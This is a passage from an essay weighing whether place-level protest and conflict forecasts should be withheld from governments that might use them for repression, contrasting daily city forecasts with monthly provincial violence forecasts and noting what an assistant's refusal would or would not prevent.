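Some critics would go further and refuse every place-level forecast. They could point out that a government needs only a place and a date to close a square, and can use cameras to identify whoever turns up. Aggregated forecasts can still show a regime where to station its police. Conditions on use work only if the government acts in good faith, which is least likely where the danger is greatest. Voule gives this view some support by recommending that police presume they should limit digital technology at protests and specifically justify each use.

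This argument is persuasive for daily forecasts of protest in particular cities, at least when the customer controls the police and no court can restrain them. There is little evidence that such forecasts have protected anyone, so refusing such customers would probably do little harm. Refusing every government would do more harm, because some police would use the forecasts to keep marchers safe.

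The argument for restriction is much weaker for monthly forecasts of violence across a province, which are of little use against a particular march. Evidence that these forecasts have saved lives is also thin, but even a small chance of getting food or mediators to the right place early could be worth a great deal. An army could still use them to decide where to send troops. But several such forecasts are already public, so an assistant that refused to produce one would keep little from the army. Its refusal might also leave an aid agency without help in adapting the forecast to the places where it works.
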